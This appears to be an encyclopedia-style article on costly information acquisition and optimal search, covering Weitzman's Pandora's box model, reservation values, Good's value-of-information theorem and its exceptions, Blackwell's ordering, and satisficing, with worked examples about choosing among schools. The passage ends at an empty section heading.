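# Costly information acquisition in sequential decisions: when to inspect an option, which to inspect first, and when to stop

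## Paying to learn what each option is worth

Costly information acquisition is the problem of choosing among options of unknown worth when learning their worth takes money, time or effort. Each thing the agent learns may improve the final choice, but the agent cannot recover what it spent to learn it. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists study the problem under several names, including search theory, optimal stopping and the Pandora's box problem.

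*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) gives the example of a student who has offers from several schools and can attend a visit day at each. One school, A, will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Another, B, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. A visit reveals exactly what a school is worth to the student, and takes time and effort worth 0.25 on the same scale. The student can also choose not to attend any school, which is worth 0.

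Each school is an *option*, an alternative the agent can choose; much of the literature calls it a "box". Its *payoff* is what the student gets from attending it, before subtracting the cost of any visits. The student doesn't know the payoff but knows the *payoff distribution*, the possible values and their probabilities. The *expected value* is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability, which is 2.5 for A (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 5) and 1.5 for B. A visit is an *inspection*, and the 0.25 is its *search cost*. Skipping school is the *outside option*, whose payoff the student can have without inspecting anything. *Recall* is the freedom to go back to an option inspected earlier, so a student who visits A and then B can still enrol at A.

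The student's probabilities before a visit are the *prior*, and those after it are the *posterior*. A visit day that reveals everything puts all the probability on one value, while weaker evidence leaves it spread over several. Suppose a friend at school A can tell whether the school is worth 1 to the student, but cannot tell 2 from 5. If the friend rules out the 1, the posterior puts 2/3 on 2 and 1/3 on 5, and the expected value of A rises from 2.5 to 3.

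### Three decisions

The student has to decide whether to visit any school, which school to visit next, and when to stop and choose. Suppose for now that the student may enrol only at a school they have visited.

Whether a visit is worthwhile depends on what the student can have without it. If the only alternative to school A is worth 0, visiting A and enrolling yields 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 on average, so the student should visit. Now suppose the student has a job offer worth 4. Three times in four, A turns out to be worth less than the job, and the student takes the job anyway. One time in four, A is worth 5, a gain of 1. The average gain is therefore 0.25, which equals the cost of the visit, so with any better job offer the student should not visit. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, used the same comparison to explain why some unemployed people do not look for work.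 Above a certain search cost, which depends on the wages a worker can expect and on the return from remaining unemployed, the worker does best not to search at all.

The other two decisions arise once more than one school is worth visiting. With both A and B available and an outside option worth 0, the main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Average payoff of the final choice | Average cost of visits | Average net result | Chance of learning A's payoff | Chance of learning B's payoff |
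|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit A only | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit B, then A | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Visit A, then B unless A is worth 5 | 3 | 0.4375 | 2.5625 | 1 | 3/4 |

A student who starts with B always has reason to visit A too. This is obvious if B is worth 0. If B is worth 3, there is a one in four chance that A is worth 5, which would be a gain of 2, so visiting A gains 0.5 on average and costs 0.25. A student who starts with A and finds a 5 can stop, because B is never worth more than 3. As Doval points out, the student ends up at the better school under either order, and starting with A only sometimes saves the second visit. The saving is 0.25 in a quarter of cases, or 0.0625 on average.

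The three decisions fully determine the last two columns of the table. Under the best plan, the student always learns what A is worth first, then learns what B is worth in three-quarters of cases. In the remaining quarter, the student rejects B without learning whether it is worth 0 or 3. Not inspecting B is correct in these cases because neither value would have changed the choice.

An agent may also want to choose an option without inspecting it. In the earlier example where the student has only school A and an outside option of 0, school A is worth at least 1 whatever the visit shows. The student will enrol in any case, so spending 0.25 on a visit gains nothing. If the school allows it, the student does better to enrol unseen. Whether inspection is *required* before choosing an option or is *optional* makes a large difference to the theory, and most of the classical results assume that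 it is required.

### The standard model

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) set out the version of the problem from which most later work starts. The model described below omits two features of the original, which are discounting and delays between paying for an inspection and seeing its result.

There are n options. Option i has a payoff xᵢ drawn from a distribution Fᵢ. The agent knows all the distributions, and the draws are independent of one another. Paying a cost cᵢ > 0 reveals xᵢ exactly. There is also an outside option with a known payoff x₀. At each stage the agent either stops and takes the best payoff found so far (or x₀, if that is better), or pays to inspect one more option. If S is the set of options the agent has inspected by the time of stopping, the final reward is

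max{xᵢ : i ∈ S or i = 0} − Σ_{i ∈ S} cᵢ

and the agent's aim is to make its expected value as large as possible.

This formula subtracts the cost of every inspection but includes only the payoff of the chosen option, a feature that Scully and Terenin (2025) call very important in *The Gittins Index*. A student who visits both schools and finds a 2 and a 0 enrols at A and ends up with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The agent pays the costs during the search and collects the payoff after it. At any stage, the costs already paid are the same whatever the agent does next, so they don't affect the decision.

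The independence of the payoffs simplifies things further. All the agent needs to remember is the best payoff so far, y, and the set U of options still uninspected. Write V(U, y) for the expected result of behaving optimally from that point on, leaving out costs already paid. Then

V(U, y) = max{ y, max_{i ∈ U} ( −cᵢ + E[V(U without i, max(y, xᵢ))] ) }

where E denotes the expected value over xᵢ, and V equals y when no options remain. The y on the right is the result of stopping now. The inner maximum picks the best option to inspect next. Comparing the two at the very start, when y = x₀, settles whether to inspect anything. For the student with schools A and B, V works out at the 2.5625 in the table.

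In principle, the agent can solve this equation by working backwards, first for every set containing one option, then for every set of two, and so on. But the number of sets doubles with each added option, so twenty options give more than a million sets, and each needs a solution for every possible y. Weitzman called the computation "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions", and his 1979 paper is of interest because it proves that the agent can avoid it.

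The symbols fit many situations besides the student's. For an employed person looking for a new job, Weitzman takes xᵢ to be the present value of the wages at firm i, and x₀ the present value of the current wage. For a shopper, the payoff at a store is the good's value minus its price there. For a firm developing rival technologies to make the same product, the payoff is the saving in production costs, the search cost is the research budget, and an x₀ of zero represents keeping the present method. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) adds the example of a company that brings job candidates in for expensive onsite interviews.

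Weitzman conceded that many of the assumptions are unrealistic. They are easiest to judge in the student's case:

- The student knows the distributions. A visit reveals where school B falls between its possible values, and never shows that those values or their probabilities were wrong. Scully and Terenin describe this as learning only in the sense of conditional probability.
- The payoffs are independent. If A and B are in the same city and the student discovers on the first visit that they dislike the city, this fails.
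- One visit reveals everything. The student cannot pay for half a visit and then decide whether the rest is worth having.
- The student must visit a school before enrolling, and every school visited keeps its offer open.
- Visits happen one at a time, with no deadline and no limit on their number.
- Only the expected result matters, so the student is indifferent to risk.

The assumption that the agent knows the search costs exactly can be relaxed. If the costs vary at random, independently of everything else, Weitzman shows that the agent can replace each cᵢ with its average and proceed as before. A limit on the number of visits matters more, because it can change which option to inspect first. Suppose the student also has an offer from Doval's third school, C, which is worth 0 with probability 2/3, 1.5 with probability 17/60 and 10 with probability 1/20, and which also costs 0.25 to visit.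 A student who can make only one visit should go to A, which yields 2.25 on average after the cost of the visit, compared with 0.675 for C. With no limit on visits, the best plan starts at C, even though C has the lowest expected value of the three.

### The secretary problem and the bandit problem

The well-known "37 per cent rule" for deciding when to stop looking solves the secretary problem, which is different from the problem in this section. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) states it in its simplest form. An employer interviews n applicants for one job, in random order. After each interview the employer knows only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones, and must either hire the applicant or reject them for good. The employer gets 1 for hiring the best of the n applicants and 0 otherwise. When n is large, the best policy is to reject the first fraction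 x of applicants and then hire the first one who is better than all the earlier ones. This finds the best applicant with probability −x ln x, which is largest at x = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, where the probability of success is also 1/e.

Interviews are free in this problem, but waiting is dangerous because the employer cannot go back to a rejected applicant. The student pays for each visit but can still choose any school seen earlier. The employer also has to pass over the early applicants, because seeing them is the only way to learn what a good applicant looks like. The student knows the distributions beforehand and can sensibly stop after a single visit. Finally, the second-best applicant is worthless to the employer, while a school that is nearly as good as the best is worth nearly as much to the student.

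Ferguson reserves the name "secretary problem" for cases in which the payoff depends only on relative ranks. Problems in which the searcher pays c per observation and receives max(X₁, …, Xₙ) − nc after n observations form a separate class, which Ferguson notes people were still confusing with the first. Real searches can fall between the two. Ferguson recounts how the astronomer Johannes Kepler, looking for a second wife after 1611, interviewed eleven candidates. After he had met the fifth, friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth. He had counted on recall, the ability to return to an earlier option, but by then she refused him. He eventually married the fifth.

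The bandit problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and can pull each one many times, keeping all the payouts. Each pull both pays something and reveals a little about the machine. A student in this position would enrol for a term at one school after another, benefiting from each term while learning about the school. In the standard search model, a visit yields only information, and the student receives a single payoff at the end.

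The difference can change what the agent should do first. Weitzman considers a firm that can collect part of a research project's reward while it is still searching. The firm might do well to start with a cheap, safe project of modest benefit, which is unlikely to be the final choice but brings in income while the firm investigates the others.

The two problems are nonetheless closely related mathematically. Scully and Terenin solve both with the Gittins index, which rates each uncertain option by the sure payoff that would be equally attractive. Doval also notes that Weitzman's model corresponds to a bandit problem, but shows that such ratings do not always give the best policy when the agent may choose an option without inspecting it.

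### Outline history

The theory grew out of statistics. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Wald had the statistician look at the data after each observation and then accept the hypothesis, reject it or take another observation, so the amount of evidence collected depended on what the evidence showed. Stigler brought the cost of finding out into economics under the name "search" in *The Economics of Information* (1961), where he argued that a buyer should canvass sellers until the cost of asking one more equals the expected saving. McCall (1970) applied optimal stopping to the labour market, with a worker who receives wage offers one at a time, at a known cost, and accepts the first that exceeds a single critical value. Weitzman (1979) let the options differ in their costs and distributions of rewards, so the agent also had to choose the order of inspection. His solution,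 Pandora's rule, ranks the options by a number calculated for each one separately. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), Christopher Sims replaced the fixed cost of learning an option's exact value with a limit on how much information a person can process, so the person also chooses how much to learn and about what.

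## The value of information

The *value of information* is the rise in the expected payoff of the final choice from learning something first. If the agent can observe a signal σ before choosing among options with payoffs xᵢ, then

value of information = E[ maxᵢ E(xᵢ | σ) ] − maxᵢ E(xᵢ)

The first term is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing the signal, averaged over the signal's possible values. The second is the expected payoff of the best choice without it. The formula leaves out the cost of the signal, so an agent who cares only about expected payoff should acquire the signal whenever it costs less than this difference.

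In this section the agent may choose an option without inspecting it, and a signal is useful only for improving the choice. For example, the student's friend at school A can tell whether the school is worth 1 to the student but cannot tell 2 from 5. If the only alternative is a job worth 1.5, a student who doesn't ask the friend enrols and expects 2.5. A student who asks enrols with probability 3/4, expecting 3, and otherwise takes the job. The expected value with asking is 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1.5 = 2.625, so the friend's information is worth 2.625 − 2.5 = 0.125.

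If the job is worth 4, the same information is worth nothing, because even good news only raises A to 3 and the student takes the job either way. In general, information that cannot change the choice has no value. If the same option is best after every possible result, its payoff averaged over those results equals its expected payoff beforehand.

### A sure payoff against an uncertain one

Suppose an option pays 0 or 100 with equal chance, and the alternative pays a sure amount s between 0 and 100. An agent who inspects the option will take it half the time, for 100, and take s the other half, which gives 50 + s/2 on average. An agent who does not inspect gets 50 or s, whichever is larger. The value of inspecting is therefore

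- s/2 when s is below 50
- (100 − s)/2 when s is above 50

The value of information is 10 when s is 20, rises to a peak of 25 when s is 50, and falls to 10 when s is 80. The agent is equally uncertain about the option at every value of s, but the mistake that inspection can prevent changes.

Doval describes this for any payoff distribution. If s is below the option's expected value, an agent who doesn't inspect takes the option and may get less than s. Inspection prevents that loss, so it is worth E[max(s − x, 0)], which increases with s. If s is above the expected value, an agent who doesn't inspect takes s and may miss something better. Inspection is then worth E[max(x − s, 0)], which decreases with s. The two values are equal when s equals the option's expected value, so inspection is worth most when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between the option and s.

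If an inspection costs 10, the agent should pay for it only when s lies between 20, the option's backup value, and 80, its reservation value. If the inspection costs more than 25, the agent should never inspect. Later sections discuss the backup and reservation values.

### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain premises, free information never lowers the expected payoff of a choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the question back through the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Others had found versions of the answer before Good, including Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage in 1954. Ramsey's note appeared in print only much later, as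 *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

To prove this, let g(j, k) be the probability that the observation gives result k, multiplied by the expected payoff of action j given that result. An agent who acts without looking must pick one action for all results, and has an expected payoff of maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k). An agent who looks first can pick the best action for each result, and has an expected payoff of Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k). The second amount cannot be smaller, because the agent who looks could still pick the same action every time. It is strictly larger unless one action is best after every result.

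Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that is best for it. Total income is at least as high under the second policy. They also point out that the theorem concerns only expected payoffs. A particular bettor may still do worse by listening to a misleading racing tip.

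The first premise is that the agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rival theory in which an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent this function might be the square of the probability. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, works through a case with two lotteries:

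| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With the squared weights, lottery 1 scores about 0.28 and lottery 2 about 0.14, so the agent prefers lottery 1. Suppose a free test would reveal whether state 3 holds. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay 0. Otherwise, lottery 2 scores 1.22 and lottery 1 scores 1.11, so the agent switches to lottery 2. Taking the test therefore amounts to choosing lottery 2, which the agent currently ranks lower, so by its present standards the agent does better to refuse the test. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which the chance of helpful evidence does not always offset.

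Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, cite a 1988 result by Peter Wakker showing that the problem arises for Buchak's theory and every other theory that breaks the "sure-thing principle", under which outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. One reply is that the agent should make a plan before the test and stick to it. "Choose lottery 1 whatever the test shows" is one of the available plans, so taking the test cannot hurt. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that this makes free evidence harmless, though "somewhat trivially". Another reply treats the refusal as a reason to reject the rival theory, since a bookmaker could charge such an agent for withholding information. Ahmed and Salow doubt that this settles the matter, because somebody who dislikes risk may reasonably see a risk in learning a little. The dispute does not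 affect the standard search model, whose agent maximises the expected result. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that under the plausible existing decision theories, Good's theorem also fails for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers.

The agent must also update by conditioning, and expect to do so. This means that after learning e, the agent sets the probability of each hypothesis to its old probability given e. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in their brain that will make them update on the opposite of whatever they observe. This prisoner has good reason to avoid evidence.

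A harder objection involves observations so blurred that the observer can't tell exactly what they have learned. In a version of the case that Ye presents, a clock has one hand and four unmarked positions, 1 to 4, and a glance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 2, the observer is left with 1, 2 and 3 and becomes two-thirds confident that the position is odd. Wherever the hand is, the glance makes the wrong answer seem more likely. Suppose the observer can bet on odd or on even, winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong. Without looking, they decline both bets and lose nothing, but after looking they always bet on the wrong answer and lose 0.6.

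Defenders of the theorem can reply that people always know what their evidence is, so an observer left with exactly 1, 2 and 3 would know this and could work out that the hand was at 2. Ahmed and Salow think the premise is far from obvious for real eyesight. Skyrms gives a more general treatment, building on *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989), which extended Good's result to uncertain evidence. This treatment relies on agents trusting their own future probabilities, meaning that if they suppose they will come to give a hypothesis probability p, they give it p now on that supposition. The clock example violates this condition, because whenever the observer would become two-thirds confident that the position is odd, it is certain to be even.

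The third premise is that the information is free, which rules out costs in time, trouble and lost opportunities as well as money. On Ye's definition, information is free only if neither gathering it nor what it shows affects how good any outcome is. Someone may decline a genetic test for an incurable disease, even when it takes no money, time or trouble and the result would help them plan their life. If they would live in dread after a bad result, the information is not free, and they have to weigh the dread against its usefulness. This explanation needs independent evidence of dread, because otherwise any refusal could count as proof of a hidden cost.

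The fourth premise, that the agent has the same actions available after looking as before, often fails when other people can respond. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good, and worth 100 to its owner and 120 to a buyer, or bad, and worth nothing to either. If neither knows which, the buyer will pay up to 60. If the owner has the car inspected for free and the buyer learns of the inspection but not the result, the buyer will withdraw an offer of 60, because an owner would accept it only for a bad car. An offer of 100 would attract good cars too, but the buyer would be paying 100 for a car worth 60 on average. The owner is left with a car worth 50 on average, 10 less than the sale at 60 would have brought. This loss comes from the buyer withdrawing the offer. If the owner could inspect in secret, the offer would stand, and they would keep a good car and sell a bad one, for an average of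 80.

Finally, looking must not affect the payoffs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it beforehand to test it.

Skyrms's other example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the chooser to take that box alone. The chooser can also take $1,000 from an open box, and may peek into the closed box before deciding. Followers of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the outcomes it is evidence for, would decline to peek. They know that they would take both boxes after peeking, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. This is no reason to refuse under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed.

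### Comparing signals

Good's theorem compares some information with none. Economists and statisticians compare two signals using an ordering named after the statistician David Blackwell. Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone who sees A could reproduce B by adding random noise. A perfect weather forecast is more informative than one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because reversing the perfect forecast on a random 30 per cent of days gives a forecast that is also right 70 per cent of the time. Blackwell proved that A is more informative than B in this sense exactly when A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem.

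Ye explains the connection in terms of plans. Someone with the perfect forecast can follow any plan that they could follow with the weaker one. They can also follow plans that the weaker forecast doesn't allow, such as carrying an umbrella on all the rainy days and no others.

For many pairs of signals, neither is more informative than the other. Suppose the student has a second friend, who can tell whether school A is worth 5 but can't tell 1 from 2. If the alternative is a job worth 1.5, the first friend's information is worth 0.125 and the second's is worth nothing, since A is still worth 1.67 on average after bad news, more than the job. If the job is worth 4, the first friend's information is worth nothing and the second's is worth 0.25. A visit is more informative than either friend, so it is worth at least as much in both cases.

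### Why weak signals are often worthless

Making a signal more informative never lowers its value, but doesn't always raise it. In the earlier example, an option pays 0 or 100 and the alternative is a sure 60. Suppose the agent can't inspect the option fully, but can run a test whose result, "0" or "100", is right with probability q. After a result of "100", the option is worth 100q on average. If q is 0.6 or less, the agent takes the sure 60 whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If q is above 0.6, the test is worth 50q − 30, which is 5 for a test that is right 70 per cent of the time and 20 for a perfect one. If the sure alternative is 50 instead, any test that is right more than half the time is worth something.

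Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the result and examined its conditions. The first is that the probabilities of the signal's possible results change smoothly as the signal grows stronger from nothing. The second is that, as the signal weakens to nothing, the agent's action after each result approaches the action the agent would take without the signal. This second condition fails if the agent starts out indifferent between two options, because even slight evidence then determines the choice. It also fails if the signal is rarely informative but settles the question when it is.

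The result does not depend on having just two actions. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the agent guesses it and loses the square of the error. A test that is right with probability 1/2 + θ/2 moves the best guess from 0 to θ or −θ, and reduces the expected loss by θ². Even weak evidence changes the agent's guess here, but a test that is right 55 per cent of the time provides only a hundredth of the benefit of a perfect one.

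Chade and Schlee show that changing the units of information does not remove the problem, provided that even the first small amount has a positive marginal cost. The signals available to the agent do matter. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far a signal is expected to move the agent's probabilities, and lets the agent choose the most useful signal of each size. The first small amount then has positive marginal value whenever information could affect the choice. With the sure alternative at 60, a test that is right 51 per cent of the time is worth nothing, but a 1 per cent chance of learning the payoff for certain is worth 0.2. If an adversary picks the signal instead, small amounts are almost always worthless. The Radner-Stiglitz result is therefore most relevant to agents who cannot choose the form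 their weak evidence takes.

### Buying a lot or nothing

In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) tested people's demand for this kind of evidence. Subjects guessed whether a jar was red or blue, which were equally likely before the draws. Sixty of the 100 balls in the jar matched its colour. A correct guess earned 1,000 tokens and a wrong one 300. Each subject got four free draws and could buy up to five more, deciding how many before seeing any of them.

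Suppose the four free draws are three red balls and one blue, so the probability of a red jar is 9/13, or about 69 per cent. The further draws are then worth the following amounts to someone who maximises expected earnings.

| Draws bought | Total value in tokens | Added by the last draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 14.9 |

One more draw cannot change the guess, and two can at most produce a tie. Three can change it if all of them are blue, which happens about 11 per cent of the time. Switching the guess then raises the chance of being correct from 40 to 60 per cent. The subject should buy all five draws if they cost less than about 6.1 tokens each, and none if they cost more. If the free draws had come out two and two, a single extra draw would have been worth 70 tokens.

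According to Chade and Schlee, Radner and Stiglitz concluded from their result that as the price of information falls, an agent may go straight from buying none to buying a substantial amount. They also concluded that agents will tend to specialise in producing information, because a little of it is no use.

Aycinena and colleagues varied the timing of the free draws. Some subjects saw two red balls and knew that two more free draws would follow after they had decided how many to buy. The probability of a red jar is again 9/13, but buying one draw now raises the number still to come to three, so that draw is worth 15.5 tokens instead of nothing. The results, from 156 students in Guatemala and California, broadly matched this reasoning. The promise of free draws led subjects to buy more when the evidence so far favoured one colour and less when it favoured neither.

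### Why the values of signals do not add up

The value of a signal depends on what else the agent will learn. Suppose a new job will be worth 100 if both the work and the town suit the agent, and 0 otherwise. Each suits with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the agent's present job is worth 60. Learning about only one of the two is worth nothing, because even if it suits, the new job is worth only 50 on average and the agent will keep the present one. Learning about both raises the expected payoff to 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 60 = 70, a gain of 10.

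The sum can also be too high. If two people both know whether an option pays 0 or 100, and the alternative is a sure 50, asking either one is worth 25. Asking both is still worth only 25.

The order of learning also matters, because the agent can stop partway. If it costs 3 to learn about the work and 3 to learn about the town, an agent who pays for both at once gains 10 − 6 = 4. An agent who asks about the work first, and about the town only if the work suits, makes the same final choice at an average cost of 4.5 and gains 5.5. An agent following the one-step rule, which values each signal as if it were the last before the choice, would stay in the present job without asking about either.

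## When to stop searching

Suppose a student can visit any number of schools, all with the same payoff distribution and search cost. The order of visits doesn't matter, so the student only has to decide when to stop. In this section, the agent must inspect an option before choosing it and, unless stated otherwise, can return to options inspected earlier (recall). The next section covers options that differ.

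Let y be the best payoff found so far. Another inspection helps only if the new payoff x is higher than y, and then it helps by x − y. The expected improvement is therefore E[max(x − y, 0)], which shrinks as y grows. The *reservation value* z is the payoff at which the expected improvement equals the search cost:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The agent should continue while y is below z and stop once y reaches z. If every school costs 0.25 to visit and is like school A, which is worth 5 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 1 or 2, then z is 4. This matches the earlier example, where the expected gain from a visit equalled its cost for a student with a job offer worth 4.

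When y is below z, the next inspection is worth its cost even if the agent stops straight after it. If y is above z, the expected improvement from the next inspection is less than its cost. Several more inspections would not pay off either, because the best payoff found never falls, so no later inspection has a larger expected improvement than the next one, and each costs the same. This argument assumes that the agent knows the payoff distribution. According to Rothschild, the usual rule for shoppers, which is to accept any price below a fixed reservation price, makes the same assumption.

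Money already spent does not appear in the equation because it is the same whatever the agent does next. If a student has visited three schools like A and found nothing better than a 2, one more visit gains the student 0.5 on average after subtracting its cost. This is true whether the first three visits cost 0.75 or nothing.

The reservation value is also what the agent can expect to get from the whole search when there is an unlimited supply of options. Ferguson derives it this way in the textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, using the example of somebody selling a house who pays c for each offer. Let V be the expected result of starting the search. A seller who rejects an offer is back at the start, apart from the money already spent, and can again expect V. The seller should therefore accept any offer above V, which means that

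V = E[max(x, V)] − c

Subtracting V from both sides gives the equation for z, so V equals z. In the example with schools like A, the student keeps looking until a school turns out to be worth 5. This takes four visits and costs 1 on average, for a net result of 4.

### Payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1

The equation has a simple solution when every payoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that x exceeds z is 1 − z, and when it does, it exceeds z by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

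z = 1 − √(2c)

With an unlimited supply of options, each inspection ends the search with probability 1 − z, so the agent makes 1/(1 − z) inspections on average.

| Search cost | Reservation value | Average number of inspections | Average payoff of the chosen option | Average total cost | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

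On average, quadrupling the cost of each inspection halves the number of inspections, so the total cost doubles and the agent ends up with a worse option. Individual searches vary a lot. At a cost of 0.02 per inspection, one search in five ends at the first option, while about one in nine takes more than ten inspections.

Dean's (2017) lecture slides on the same model, *Search and Satisficing*, list other factors that change the reservation value. Adding a fixed amount to every payoff raises it by that amount. Spreading the payoffs more widely around the same average also raises it, because the agent benefits from the better options and can reject the worse ones. If payoffs ran only from 0.25 to 0.75, the reservation value at a cost of 0.02 would be about 0.61 instead of 0.8.

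An agent who gets the stopping point slightly wrong loses little. When each inspection costs 0.02, the best rule is to accept anything above 0.8, which takes 5 inspections on average and nets 0.8. Accepting anything above 0.7 takes 3.3 inspections on average and nets 0.783, while holding out for 0.9 takes 10 and nets 0.75. Setting the threshold 0.1 too low therefore loses about a third as much as setting it 0.1 too high.

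### Fixing the number of inspections in advance

In Stigler's 1961 model, the buyer decides beforehand how many sellers to ask and then takes the best price. With payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the buyer chooses n to maximise

n/(n + 1) − nc

If each inspection costs 0.02 and the number of inspections is fixed in advance, the best number is 6. The sixth inspection adds 0.024 to the expected payoff, more than it costs, and a seventh would add only 0.018. The expected payoff after inspection costs is 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737, compared with 0.8 for an agent who decides after each inspection whether to continue.

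The buyer who decides step by step gets a better option on average (0.9 against 0.857) and makes fewer inspections (5 on average against 6). In about two-thirds of cases, one of the first five options is already worth more than 0.8, but the buyer with the fixed plan pays to inspect the sixth anyway. In about a quarter of cases, none of the six is worth 0.8, and the buyer with the fixed plan stops even though another inspection would be worthwhile.

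The comparison above leaves out waiting time. If results take a long time to arrive, inspecting a fixed number of options can still be the better plan. For example, someone who has to wait two months for each answer may do better to send six applications at once.

### Running out of options

The number of options is usually limited, but with recall this doesn't change when the agent should stop. Dean shows this by working backwards. If one option is left, the agent should inspect it when y is below z and stop otherwise. If two are left and y is below z, inspecting one is worthwhile on its own, and having another in reserve can only help. If two are left and y is above z, the agent would not inspect the second after the first, because y would still be above z. The agent is therefore choosing between stopping and making a single inspection, and stopping is better. The same reasoning applies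 to any larger number of options.

At a cost of 0.02, an agent holding 0.85 should therefore stop even with a hundred options left, and one holding 0.75 should continue even with only one left. The number of options affects only how well the agent can expect to do, because an agent with few options is more likely to inspect them all without finding anything worth 0.8.

Without recall, an agent who rejects an option has to rely on the ones still to come. The *threshold* is the lowest payoff at which the agent should stop. If one option is left, it will be worth 0.5 on average and cost 0.02 to inspect, so the threshold is 0.48. If two are left, an agent who moves on can take the first if it is worth more than 0.48 and otherwise try the last. Moving on is then worth (1 + 0.48²)/2 − 0.02 = 0.595 on average, so the threshold is 0.595. Each further threshold is calculated from the previous one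 in the same way.

| Options left | Threshold with recall | Threshold without recall | Expected result of starting with this many options, with recall | The same, without recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.657 | 0.698 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agent without recall, who cannot return to earlier options, lowers its threshold as the options run out, and may accept a 0.5 after rejecting a 0.65. When the supply of options is unlimited, the threshold is the same with or without recall. Ferguson explains that an agent who was right to pass over a 0.7 faces the same situation after the next inspection, and would be right to pass over it again. The agent therefore never goes back, and being able to do so has no value.

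Many markets fall between full recall and no recall. Marcu and Noussair (2022) observe in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option* that economists usually assume shoppers can return to earlier offers and job seekers cannot. But a shopper who returns to an earlier seller may find that the price has changed or that the item, such as a concert ticket, has sold out.

### Satisficing

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed that people choose by looking through options one at a time until they find one that is good enough. He later called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". In Dean's example, a car buyer first sets requirements, such as an automatic gearbox and a price under $10,000. The buyer then looks at the cars in turn and buys the first that meets them all. If none does, the buyer goes back to the best one.

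Like a satisficer, an agent who follows the reservation-value rule stops at the first option that is good enough, with the reservation value z as the standard. This standard changes with the search cost and the payoff distribution, whereas a satisficer may have a fixed standard based on needs, habit or past experience.

A fixed acceptance threshold can work well over a moderate range of inspection costs. Suppose payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the supply of options is unlimited, and an agent always accepts the first option worth at least 0.7. This rule is optimal when each inspection costs 0.045. It nets 0.783 on average at a cost of 0.02, where the best rule nets 0.8, and 0.583 at a cost of 0.08, where the best rule nets 0.6. It does worse at more extreme costs. At a cost of 0.18, it nets 0.25 instead of 0.4, because the agent makes more than three inspections on average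 when fewer than two would be best.

It is hard to tell from final choices alone whether people satisfice. Dean points out that if a person's search order can vary, any set of choices fits the theory, since whatever they chose could have been the first good enough option they saw. If the order never changes, their choices look just like those of someone who compares everything and picks the best.

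### Watching people search

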